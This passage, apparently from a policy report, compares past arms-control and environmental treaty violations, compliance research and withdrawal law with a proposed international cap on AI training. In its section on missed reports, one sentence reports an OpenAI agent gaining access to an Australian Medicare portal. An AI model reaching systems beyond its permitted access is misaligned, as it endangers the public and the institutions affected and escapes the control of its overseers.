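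The right comparison may also change over time. Vaynman and Volpe rate biotechnology before 1953 like nuclear technology: it had few uses, though military and civilian ones were hard to tell apart. They move it into the dead zone after the molecular biology revolution made it useful almost everywhere. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, such training could enter the dead zone too, and much faster. Inspectors who now need to find clusters of thousands of chips would then be looking for something closer to a germ laboratory.

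## Partial compliance in past treaties

A Party that breaks a treaty rarely breaks all of it. It may admit inspectors to one building and hide the next, or obey a limit while preparing to exceed it. Partial compliance means keeping some duties of a treaty while breaking, delaying or narrowing others. Past treaties offer cases of five kinds, each with a likely counterpart under an AI agreement:

| Kind of violation | Past case | AI counterpart |
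|---|---|---|
| Hidden programme | Iraq's nuclear weapons effort, Soviet germ weapons | An undeclared cluster |
| Staying close to the line | Iran's uranium enrichment | Training runs just under a threshold |
| Incomplete declaration | Syria's chemical weapons | A chip register with gaps |
| Breach by private firms | CFC-11 from eastern China | A developer that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge |
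| Missed paperwork | Annual reports on biological research | A late incident report |

### Hidden programmes

Iraq joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without the agency noticing. Baute, who led the agency's Iraq office, writes that Iraq did much of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings it had not declared. Inspectors checked only declared material and buildings, because governments assumed that a state which had promised not to build a bomb would keep its word. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the press had speculated for years but there was no hard information, and national governments held what little else was known.

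Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. According to IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraq declared on 18 April that it had nothing to report. In late June guards kept inspectors out of two sites and removed equipment, and photographs strengthened the suspicion that the equipment came from a secret enrichment plant. On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. The agency's board declared Iraq in breach eleven days later. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had secretly made and separated plutonium inside buildings under safeguards.

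A former inspector, writing on exportcontrols.info, says Iraq's nuclear programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. In August 1995, after the general who had run its weapons programmes left the country, Iraq disclosed a faster plan, begun soon after it invaded Kuwait, to recover weapons material from reactor fuel.

The Security Council had allowed 45 days to destroy or remove what was left, but the work took until early 1994. The agency later concluded, in a summary published by the Acronym Institute, that there was no indication Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon and that all its weapons-usable material had left the country. After inspectors withdrew in December 1998, satellite images and purchasing records were not enough to determine whether the programme had resumed. The inspectors returned in late 2002 and had found no sign that it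 had by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. Baute was defending his own agency, but American investigators who searched the country after the invasion did not find a revived programme either.

No government would grant such access to its data centres unless it had lost a war. But an AI agreement could borrow a narrower rule that lets inspectors enter every building at a declared site. A government might well hide a cluster on a declared campus, where power lines, cooling and a busy car park would attract no attention.

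The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and had no inspectors. It was one of the three governments chosen to keep the treaty's official documents. Shortly before the treaty took effect, it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

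In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved it only in 1994, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

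By then an insider had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to it. The three governments then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s before any outsider had entered the Russian military's own biological sites. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

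A secret training run would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, so fewer could defect, and it would be very unlikely to cause an accident whose effects outsiders could map.

### Staying close to the line

Iran has also hidden nuclear work, but for much of the past two decades it has openly done things that the NPT does not clearly forbid. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) covers the main events up to September 2026. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported, and inspectors reached them in February 2003. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and later imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching.

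Part of Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency was about when it had to report new nuclear plants. In 2003 Iran accepted a rule that a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. In 2007 it announced that it would return to an older rule, which let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It did not disclose the enrichment plant it was building at Fordow until September 2009, and it claimed to have met its obligations. The agency replied that Iran could not change the rule alone. Yet when Iran withheld plans for two reactors on the same grounds, the agency's legal adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that this was in itself a breach.

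The 2015 nuclear deal set a clearer limit. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67% uranium-235 and accepted extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of this isotope, most power reactors need a few per cent, and weapons usually need about 90%. Iran kept to the deal until after the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, citing a clause that let it stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned. France, Germany and Britain rejected that argument, although the US government has read the clause in Iran's favour.

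In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. FDD, an American think tank with a hard line on Iran, estimates that reaching this level takes 99% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 that the NPT does not prohibit 60% enrichment and that inspectors were monitoring all of it. The claim about the treaty is literally correct, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. But Iran had stopped allowing the extra inspections in February 2021, and the agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors could weigh the 60% uranium but could not rule out a secret plant where Iran might finish enriching it.

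By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to an IAEA yardstick reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. But the formal finding of non-compliance that month concerned much older activity. Inspectors had visited three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found traces of uranium that Iran never fully explained (IAEA, 2025). The agency concluded that the sites belonged to a secret nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025).

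The board adopted its finding on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks.

France, Germany and Britain then restored UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which the Security Council had approved with the 2015 deal. Normally a permanent member can veto sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions returned 30 days after a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions. The three governments complained on 28 August, and sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China call the step unlawful and have not accepted it.

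In September 2025, Iran agreed in Cairo to new inspection arrangements. It cancelled them on 20 November, when the IAEA's board demanded full information on Iran's uranium. Almost all inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026) judged the Council unlikely to act.

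In its next report, in November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Its inspectors had seen only the power station at Bushehr since the summer, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the day the bombing began.

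Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that monitoring cannot proceed under threat of attack but will resume when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 29 November, its nuclear chief added that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

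The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and the American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that enrichment had not resumed. However, inspectors can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is, which they could do before the strikes. Iran also now has an argument for keeping inspectors out that some governments accept.

A Party could approach a training cap in the same way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it could get permission to train a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, 90% of the cap, under inspection. If it then expelled the inspectors and continued training on 10,000 H100s at half speed, it would exceed the cap in under six hours and reach ten times the cap in a little over three weeks. Other governments would have much less time to debate a response than the four years they had with Iran's 60% enriched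 uranium.

### An incomplete declaration

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare and destroy its chemical weapons and the facilities where it made them. Syria joined in September 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The United States and Russia had agreed on a timetable for destroying them, and the Security Council made it binding. The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship on 23 June 2014, during a civil war, and contractors finished destroying the chemicals in January 2016.

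Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false. Within months, the OPCW set up a team to check it. Samples showed traces of nerve agents and their ingredients at sites where Syria had not admitted to making or handling them. Syria amended its declaration about twenty times, usually after inspectors found something, and said it had no records that could settle the remaining questions. It later refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which stalled the talks. After ten years, 19 of the 26 questions the team had raised were still open.

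The missing weapons posed a real danger. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. That February, Russia and China had already blocked UN sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. The strongest penalty the Convention's Parties imposed was suspending Syria's vote in the OPCW, in April 2021. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need checking, several times the number Assad had declared.

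Gaps in a register of AI chips would be easier to expose than those in Syria's declaration, because chip factories and sellers would have their own records. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers a Party registers with those that suppliers shipped there. The comparison would miss smuggled chips and chips from a factory the Party itself controlled. It would also turn up honest mistakes, because companies lose, scrap and resell equipment. The Syrian case suggests that a government that corrects its register only after inspectors find missing chips is probably hiding others.

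### A breach by private firms

The Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to end production by 2010 of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily faster, but Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had slowed. They calculated that global emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year (roughly a quarter) higher than in the preceding decade, and they suspected new production in eastern Asia.

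Two coastal stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, helped locate the source. They measure the air many times a day, and CFC-11 levels rose sharply when the wind came from certain parts of China. Working backwards from the wind patterns, Matt Rigby and colleagues found in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019) that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mostly around Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers, and eighteen companies told it that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

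China's government sent inspectors to foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. It reported finding only small amounts of CFC-11, far less than the air measurements implied. But emissions fell. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021) that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 less than the yearly average for 2014–2017 and below the region's level before the violation.

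The stations could not monitor western China or most of the rest of Asia, so part of the worldwide rise has no confirmed source. The violation had lasted about five years before anyone published evidence of it.

No evidence has emerged that Beijing ordered or approved the production, and once scientists had published the location, the government had little reason to protect a few small factories. A government might act as quickly to stop a start-up that had trained a model above the cap without permission. If the developer were a national champion, or the model were already useful to the army, the same government might prefer not to investigate. Other governments would also have much less evidence, because training leaves nothing in the air that a neighbouring country could measure.

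### Missed paperwork

In 1986 the Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are due by 15 April. Because the Parties adopted the practice at a conference and never wrote it into the treaty, it binds them politically but not legally. Around 2011, about 70 of some 165 Parties submitted reports. The share first passed half in the early 2020s.

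A government that sends no report faces no consequences. Most of those that don't report are small or poor states with little to declare, most likely because no official has the job. A small support office opened in Geneva in 2007 to send reminders and help with the forms, and participation has risen slowly since then. By contrast, almost every Party to the Montreal Protocol reports each year. The Parties discuss late reporters by name, and a developing country needs data on its consumption to qualify for the extra time and money the protocol offers.

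A high reporting rate would be weak evidence that the reports were honest. The Soviet Union submitted its reports on time in the late 1980s but left out its weapons programme.

Late reports matter more when they concern an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, hours after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

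No such convention exists for AI. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government. The delay broke no treaty, because no treaty required the company or the United States to report the incident.

If the US and Australia had both been Parties to an agreement on incident reports, the duty to report would have fallen on the US government, which would first have had to learn of the incident from OpenAI. The drafters would need to decide when the reporting period begins. If it begins when the government learns of an incident, a company's delay would not count against anyone under the treaty. If it begins when the company learns of it, a government could be in breach before it knew of the incident, which would give it a strong reason to set its companies a short deadline in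 law. Australia could also have found the intrusion in its own records, as Sweden found the fallout, but only if its staff had been able to recognise an AI agent's activity.

### Why some violations ended sooner

Finding a violation and ending it took very different lengths of time:

| Case | Time until outsiders had strong evidence | What happened after that |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 10 years | Inspectors dismantled it in about 3 years |
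| Soviet germ weapons | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force | Admission after 3 years; military sites never opened |
| Iran's secret enrichment work | About 17 years | Still in dispute 24 years later |
| Syria's declaration | Less than a year | Unresolved until the government fell a decade later |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | About 5 years | Emissions back to normal within about a year |

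Outsiders discovered the Syria and CFC-11 cases soonest, and in both they had their own measurements. They did not need China's permission to take the CFC-11 measurements. Iraq's programme, the Soviet programme and Iran's early enrichment work each stayed hidden for about a decade or more, while outsiders had little beyond the government's word and occasional rumours. A war, a defector and an exile group, respectively, exposed them. Measurement did not make anyone comply, however. After samples exposed Syria's false declaration and Iran's undeclared sites, both governments kept giving poor answers for years.

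Inspectors settled disputes over compliance faster when they actually had access on demand. In 1991, they disproved Iraq's account in less than eight weeks. Syria and Iran had also promised access, but each could delay a visit, clean up a site or refuse a visa, and the inspectors could do little more than report it.

Syria is the clearest evidence that agreement between powerful states matters, because the country and the treaty stayed the same while the politics changed. When the United States and Russia agreed in 2013, 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were removed from a war zone in nine months. Once they disagreed, the OPCW could not get reliable answers about the rest. Russia and China voted for the Security Council's sanctions on Iran before 2015, which were followed by a deal that Iran kept for three years. Neither country supports the sanctions of 2025, and inspectors have less access than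 before, although the bombing is an obvious alternative explanation for the reduced access.

How much the violator would lose by complying probably mattered as much as any of these factors. For China, enforcing its own ban meant more expensive foam, whereas Assad would have given up a weapon during a war he was losing. Five famous cases are not enough to separate these causes, and they exclude undiscovered violations.

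In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate a third country's chemical weapons, those of Syria. An AI agreement would mostly limit training done by the United States and China themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a complaint about a large American or Chinese cluster would go to a council in which the accused government has a veto.

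## Whether treaties change what states do

Researchers who look beyond the famous violations usually find that states keep most of their treaty promises. This record does not show that treaties change what states do, because governments choose which treaties to join. A country that has never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the NPT, but can then be counted as one of the treaty's successes.

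Suppose that 100 countries may join a treaty banning a weapon. Ten of them are interested in the weapon, and half of those ten will try to build it whether they join or not:

| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with no interest in the weapon | 90 | 0 |
| Interested countries | 2, of which 1 tries to build it | 8, of which 4 try to build it |
| Share of the group that tries | 1 in 92, or about 1% | 4 in 8, or 50% |

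This treaty has no effect, yet non-members are 46 times as likely as members to try to build the weapon. Statisticians call this a selection effect. A fair comparison would include only the ten countries interested in the weapon, but governments rarely disclose that interest.

### Why states break their promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom set out to cheat, because governments negotiate treaties that suit them and officials find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider it each time. They traced most breaches to unclear wording, to governments without the means to do what they had agreed, and to the time that large economic and social changes take. They preferred to treat a breach as a shared problem, with the other Parties helping to settle what the treaty means, offering money and expertise, and making everyone's conduct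 easier to see. They thought sanctions were expensive and hard to justify as a way of enforcing treaties, since only major powers could impose them alone.

Russia's closure of its CFC factories fits much of this account. In 1995 Russia told the other Parties to the Montreal Protocol that, because of the state of its economy, it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. But the Parties had also restricted where Russia could export CFCs, so Russia was under pressure as well as receiving help.

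Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance was indeed high, but that governments may comply without being forced to because they choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

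Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually offers a larger gain to a state that cheats while the others comply, so it needs a heavier punishment. In a simplified version of their argument, a treaty is worth 10 a year to a state, and the other Parties respond to a breach by suspending it. If a benefit next year is worth 95% of the same benefit now, as Downs and colleagues assume, the threat of suspension deters cheating only up to a point:

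| Length of suspension | Largest one-off gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|
| 2 years | About 19 |
| 5 years | About 43 |
| 10 years | About 76 |
| For ever | 190 |

Downs and colleagues considered two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty that cut both tariffs by 5% would survive if each country expected a breach to end cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

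They then looked for deep agreements that had worked without enforcement, and found few. The 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. The Montreal Protocol, in their view, mostly wrote down cuts that companies were already prepared to make. That judgement is more plausible for the original 1987 text, which required only a 50% cut in CFCs, than for the complete phase-out that Parties adopted three years later. But the phase-out is not a clear example of a deep agreement working without enforcement, because it came with trade restrictions.

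The treaties that ended the Cold War are harder to explain. Downs and colleagues doubted that these treaties required as much change as they appeared to, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This objection is weak for the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by June 1991, six months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The treaty had intrusive inspections but no penalties, although either government could have responded to a breach by building missiles again.

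The best evidence for Downs and colleagues comes from trade, where enforcement grew as the rules became stricter. Under the earlier system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When governments accepted deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the WTO and made its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected them. But enforcement still depends on the strongest members. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so from December 2019 the WTO's appeals court could no longer hear cases, and a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing.

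Downs and colleagues also dispute the idea that breaches are mostly accidents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, as did an Italian cruiser, and nobody could blame either breach on poor drafting or a lack of money. Their example of two American aircraft carriers is weaker. The carriers were about 36,000 tons, 3,000 over the limit, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Chayes and Chayes had this kind of dispute over wording in mind.

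### Two answers about the same IMF commitment

The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides an unusually good test of whether a legal promise changes behaviour. Under Article VIII, a country may not restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. New members could keep their existing restrictions until they chose to accept the article, and many waited for decades. Researchers can therefore compare members that had accepted it with members that had not.

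Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that accepting Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement made governments less likely to restrict payments. The effect was strongest where governments had only recently removed restrictions and had a reputation to rebuild. Governments were also more likely to comply if their neighbours did. Simmons thought that competition for business did more to make governments comply than pressure from the IMF.

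von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the two groups already differed before anyone promised anything. The Fund itself had advised members in 1960 to remove their restrictions first, and to accept Article VIII only when they did not expect to need them again. A researcher can adjust for a country's trade or reserves, but not for its government's private determination to keep payments free. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to accept the article together with later behaviour, and allowed unmeasured causes of one to influence the other. Once she had done so, the legal commitment had little effect of its own. On her account, Article VIII mainly screened countries, identifying those that would have complied anyway.

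Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also argued that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes were distributed. When they compared countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, they found effects close to Simmons' original ones. But this method, called matching, can pair countries only on traits researchers have measured, so it does not remove von Stein's worry about hidden motives.

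A change of government gives a better test, because the new leaders did not choose the commitment. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), by Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren, found that Article VIII still made restrictions less likely after power passed to parties less friendly to open markets than those that had accepted it. This suggests that the article constrained some governments, although they stood to gain far less by breaking it than a state might gain from a secret weapon.

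### Does the NPT stop countries from seeking the bomb?

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from states' reasons for joining it. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six had found less proliferation among members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's unit of analysis was one country in one year. To estimate how likely each country was to join the treaty, whatever that country said about its intentions, they drew on the method in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013). This method infers a government's preferences from the treaties it has and has not joined, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale according to their votes. Fuhrmann and Lupu then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures.

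In the matched data, a country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, or about five-sixths lower for members. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tested whether an unmeasured cause could reverse the finding, and concluded that it would have to be very strong.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the think tank CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but says statistics probably cannot settle the question. Some NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in return for civilian technology. In a third group, leaders with nuclear ambitions inherited a treaty their predecessors had ratified, as Iran's revolutionary government did in 1979. Only the last two groups can provide evidence that the treaty constrains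 states, but these countries have good reason to appear to belong to the first, so their treaty records may not reveal their ambitions.

The data are also thin. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when several programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result. There is even less data on other kinds of arms control. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which compares adversaries' attempts to limit their ordinary armed forces, includes only 22 cases from the whole period since the First World War.

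Defenders of the NPT can point out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes. The treaty may have had a strong effect, but another possible explanation is that few members wanted the bomb and powerful countries stopped those that did.

### Sanctions and collusion between superpowers

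Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) shows that selection can also hide a policy's success. American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes already under way. Miller argued that this is because the threat of sanctions deters leaders who depend on the United States for trade or protection from starting one, so the only governments left to punish are those with little to lose.

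Miller tested this using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. The United States made its threat credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology. If the threat worked, dependence on the United States should have begun to discourage new nuclear weapons programmes at about that time, and Miller found that it did. Afterwards, only isolated, inward-looking governments tried to get them.

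South Korea shows how hard it is to credit either the treaty or American pressure alone for a state's restraint. It ratified the NPT in April 1975 while secretly working towards a weapon and planning to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in January 1976 after the United States threatened their alliance and South Korea's civilian nuclear programme. Membership did not stop the weapons project, but it made the project a breach of the treaty, which strengthened the American case against it.

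In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman asked why the superpowers enforced nonproliferation when each could have gained from arming its own allies. They used a formal model and historical evidence to argue that the two were colluding, like companies that agree not to undercut each other. Each would hold back its allies if the other did the same, and together they could put more pressure on other states than either could alone. The Soviet Union strongly opposed a US plan for a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies, including West Germany, and the United States gave up the plan. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa, which was then outside the NPT. The Soviet Union told the United States, both protested, and the test did not take place.

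If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers caused some of the effect that a statistical study attributes to membership, and that effect could shrink when they stop cooperating. *Durable institution under fire?* similarly warns that the treaty, which did well under two superpowers and later one, may do worse as power spreads among more states.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined evidence from many fields. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, their statistical synthesis used the 82 better studies, which covered 53 treaties.

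Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no measurable benefit on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman report in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes.

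The finding about enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. The evidence on timing has the same problem. Studies that measured effects from signature found the largest ones, and Hoffman said in Democracy Without Borders that effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. He and his colleagues suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the later legal steps do, but governments may also sign when they have already begun to change. Signatures can also be short-lived. President Trump "unsigned" the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019, as Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Sealed*, an article on what unratified arms-control treaties mean for AI.

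The averages also depend partly on how much data each study had. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A treaty that reduces some harm by 5 percentage points scores 1 if the uncertainty is 5 points, but 5 if a study with 25 times as much data reduces the uncertainty to 1 point. Trade treaties may therefore score higher partly because governments have kept detailed trade figures for decades.

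This approach works worst for security treaties. The synthesis included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes every bilateral arms agreement, including SALT and the US–Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles. The study plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, focused on health and did not include security among its examples of policy areas. A treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster also gives researchers little to count. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of these treaties may lack good studies, so the average is weak evidence that arms control fails.

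Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014) that human rights monitors have become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct now gets a worse score than it would have in 1980. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the convention against torture looked better than other countries instead of worse. Inspections of data centres could likewise make compliance with an AI agreement seem to decline, because the number of known breaches would rise as inspectors got better at finding them.

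### A demanding agreement between few states

A cap on AI training like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be far deeper than most treaties in these studies, because it would stop work on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. An agreement to report serious incidents would be much shallower. If the United States and China signed one and complied for five years, that would be poor evidence that they would comply with a cap.

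Chayes and Chayes's account fits the shallower duties better. Governments will disagree about what counts as an incident, and a small country may have nobody able to test a frontier model. Punishing such failures would mostly discourage states from joining, whereas money, training and clearer definitions could correct them.

For the cap, the length of the punishment matters less than whether the breach can be undone. Downs and colleagues' tariff example works because a country that cheats gains only until the others respond. In the simplified version above, a cheating country loses 10 a year if the treaty is suspended for ever. If a forbidden training run gave it a lasting advantage worth 12 a year, it would still come out ahead. The other Parties would have to withdraw benefits beyond those of the treaty, or stop the run before it finished. Suspending the cap would also allow further dangerous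 training.

Trade agreements avoid this difficulty because members can withdraw a benefit from one country without affecting the others. Members could similarly withhold chips from a country that has to import them. Miller's findings suggest that a government that depends on American or Chinese technology might never begin a forbidden project if it expected to lose its supply, in which case nobody would see that the threat had worked. The threat would be much weaker against the United States and China themselves.

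Averages across some 190 countries are also weak evidence of how any two of them will behave. If either the United States or China broke an AI agreement, it would fail even if the typical state complied and the average looked good. The history that Coe and Vaynman describe is a closer parallel, since Washington and Moscow enforced a rule together despite being rivals. But they enforced it on other states while each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas a training cap would also bind the states enforcing it.

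## Withdrawal

A government that no longer wants to comply with a treaty can leave it instead of breaking it. If the United States lawfully left an agreement on AI training, the other Parties could not call anything it trained afterwards a breach. The value of a cap on training to them therefore depends partly on how easily a Party can leave.

### The legal routes out

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty only as that treaty or the Convention allows. Most states that leave use the treaty's withdrawal clause. Article 54 also lets a state leave at any time if all the parties consent.

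Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it can show that the Parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. In August 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other Party agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the treaty.

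A state can also claim a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. It must show that the Parties did not foresee the change, that they consented because of the earlier circumstances, and that the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected such a claim by Hungary, which wanted to abandon a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. The Court did not think that advances in environmental knowledge were completely unforeseen, and it noted that the treaty allowed the two countries to take them into account.

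Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a Non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the Parties. That argument would be weak under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because its rules on Non-parties show that the drafters foresaw the danger. A Party that cited better training methods would also have a weak case, since the Parties can change the draft's thresholds.

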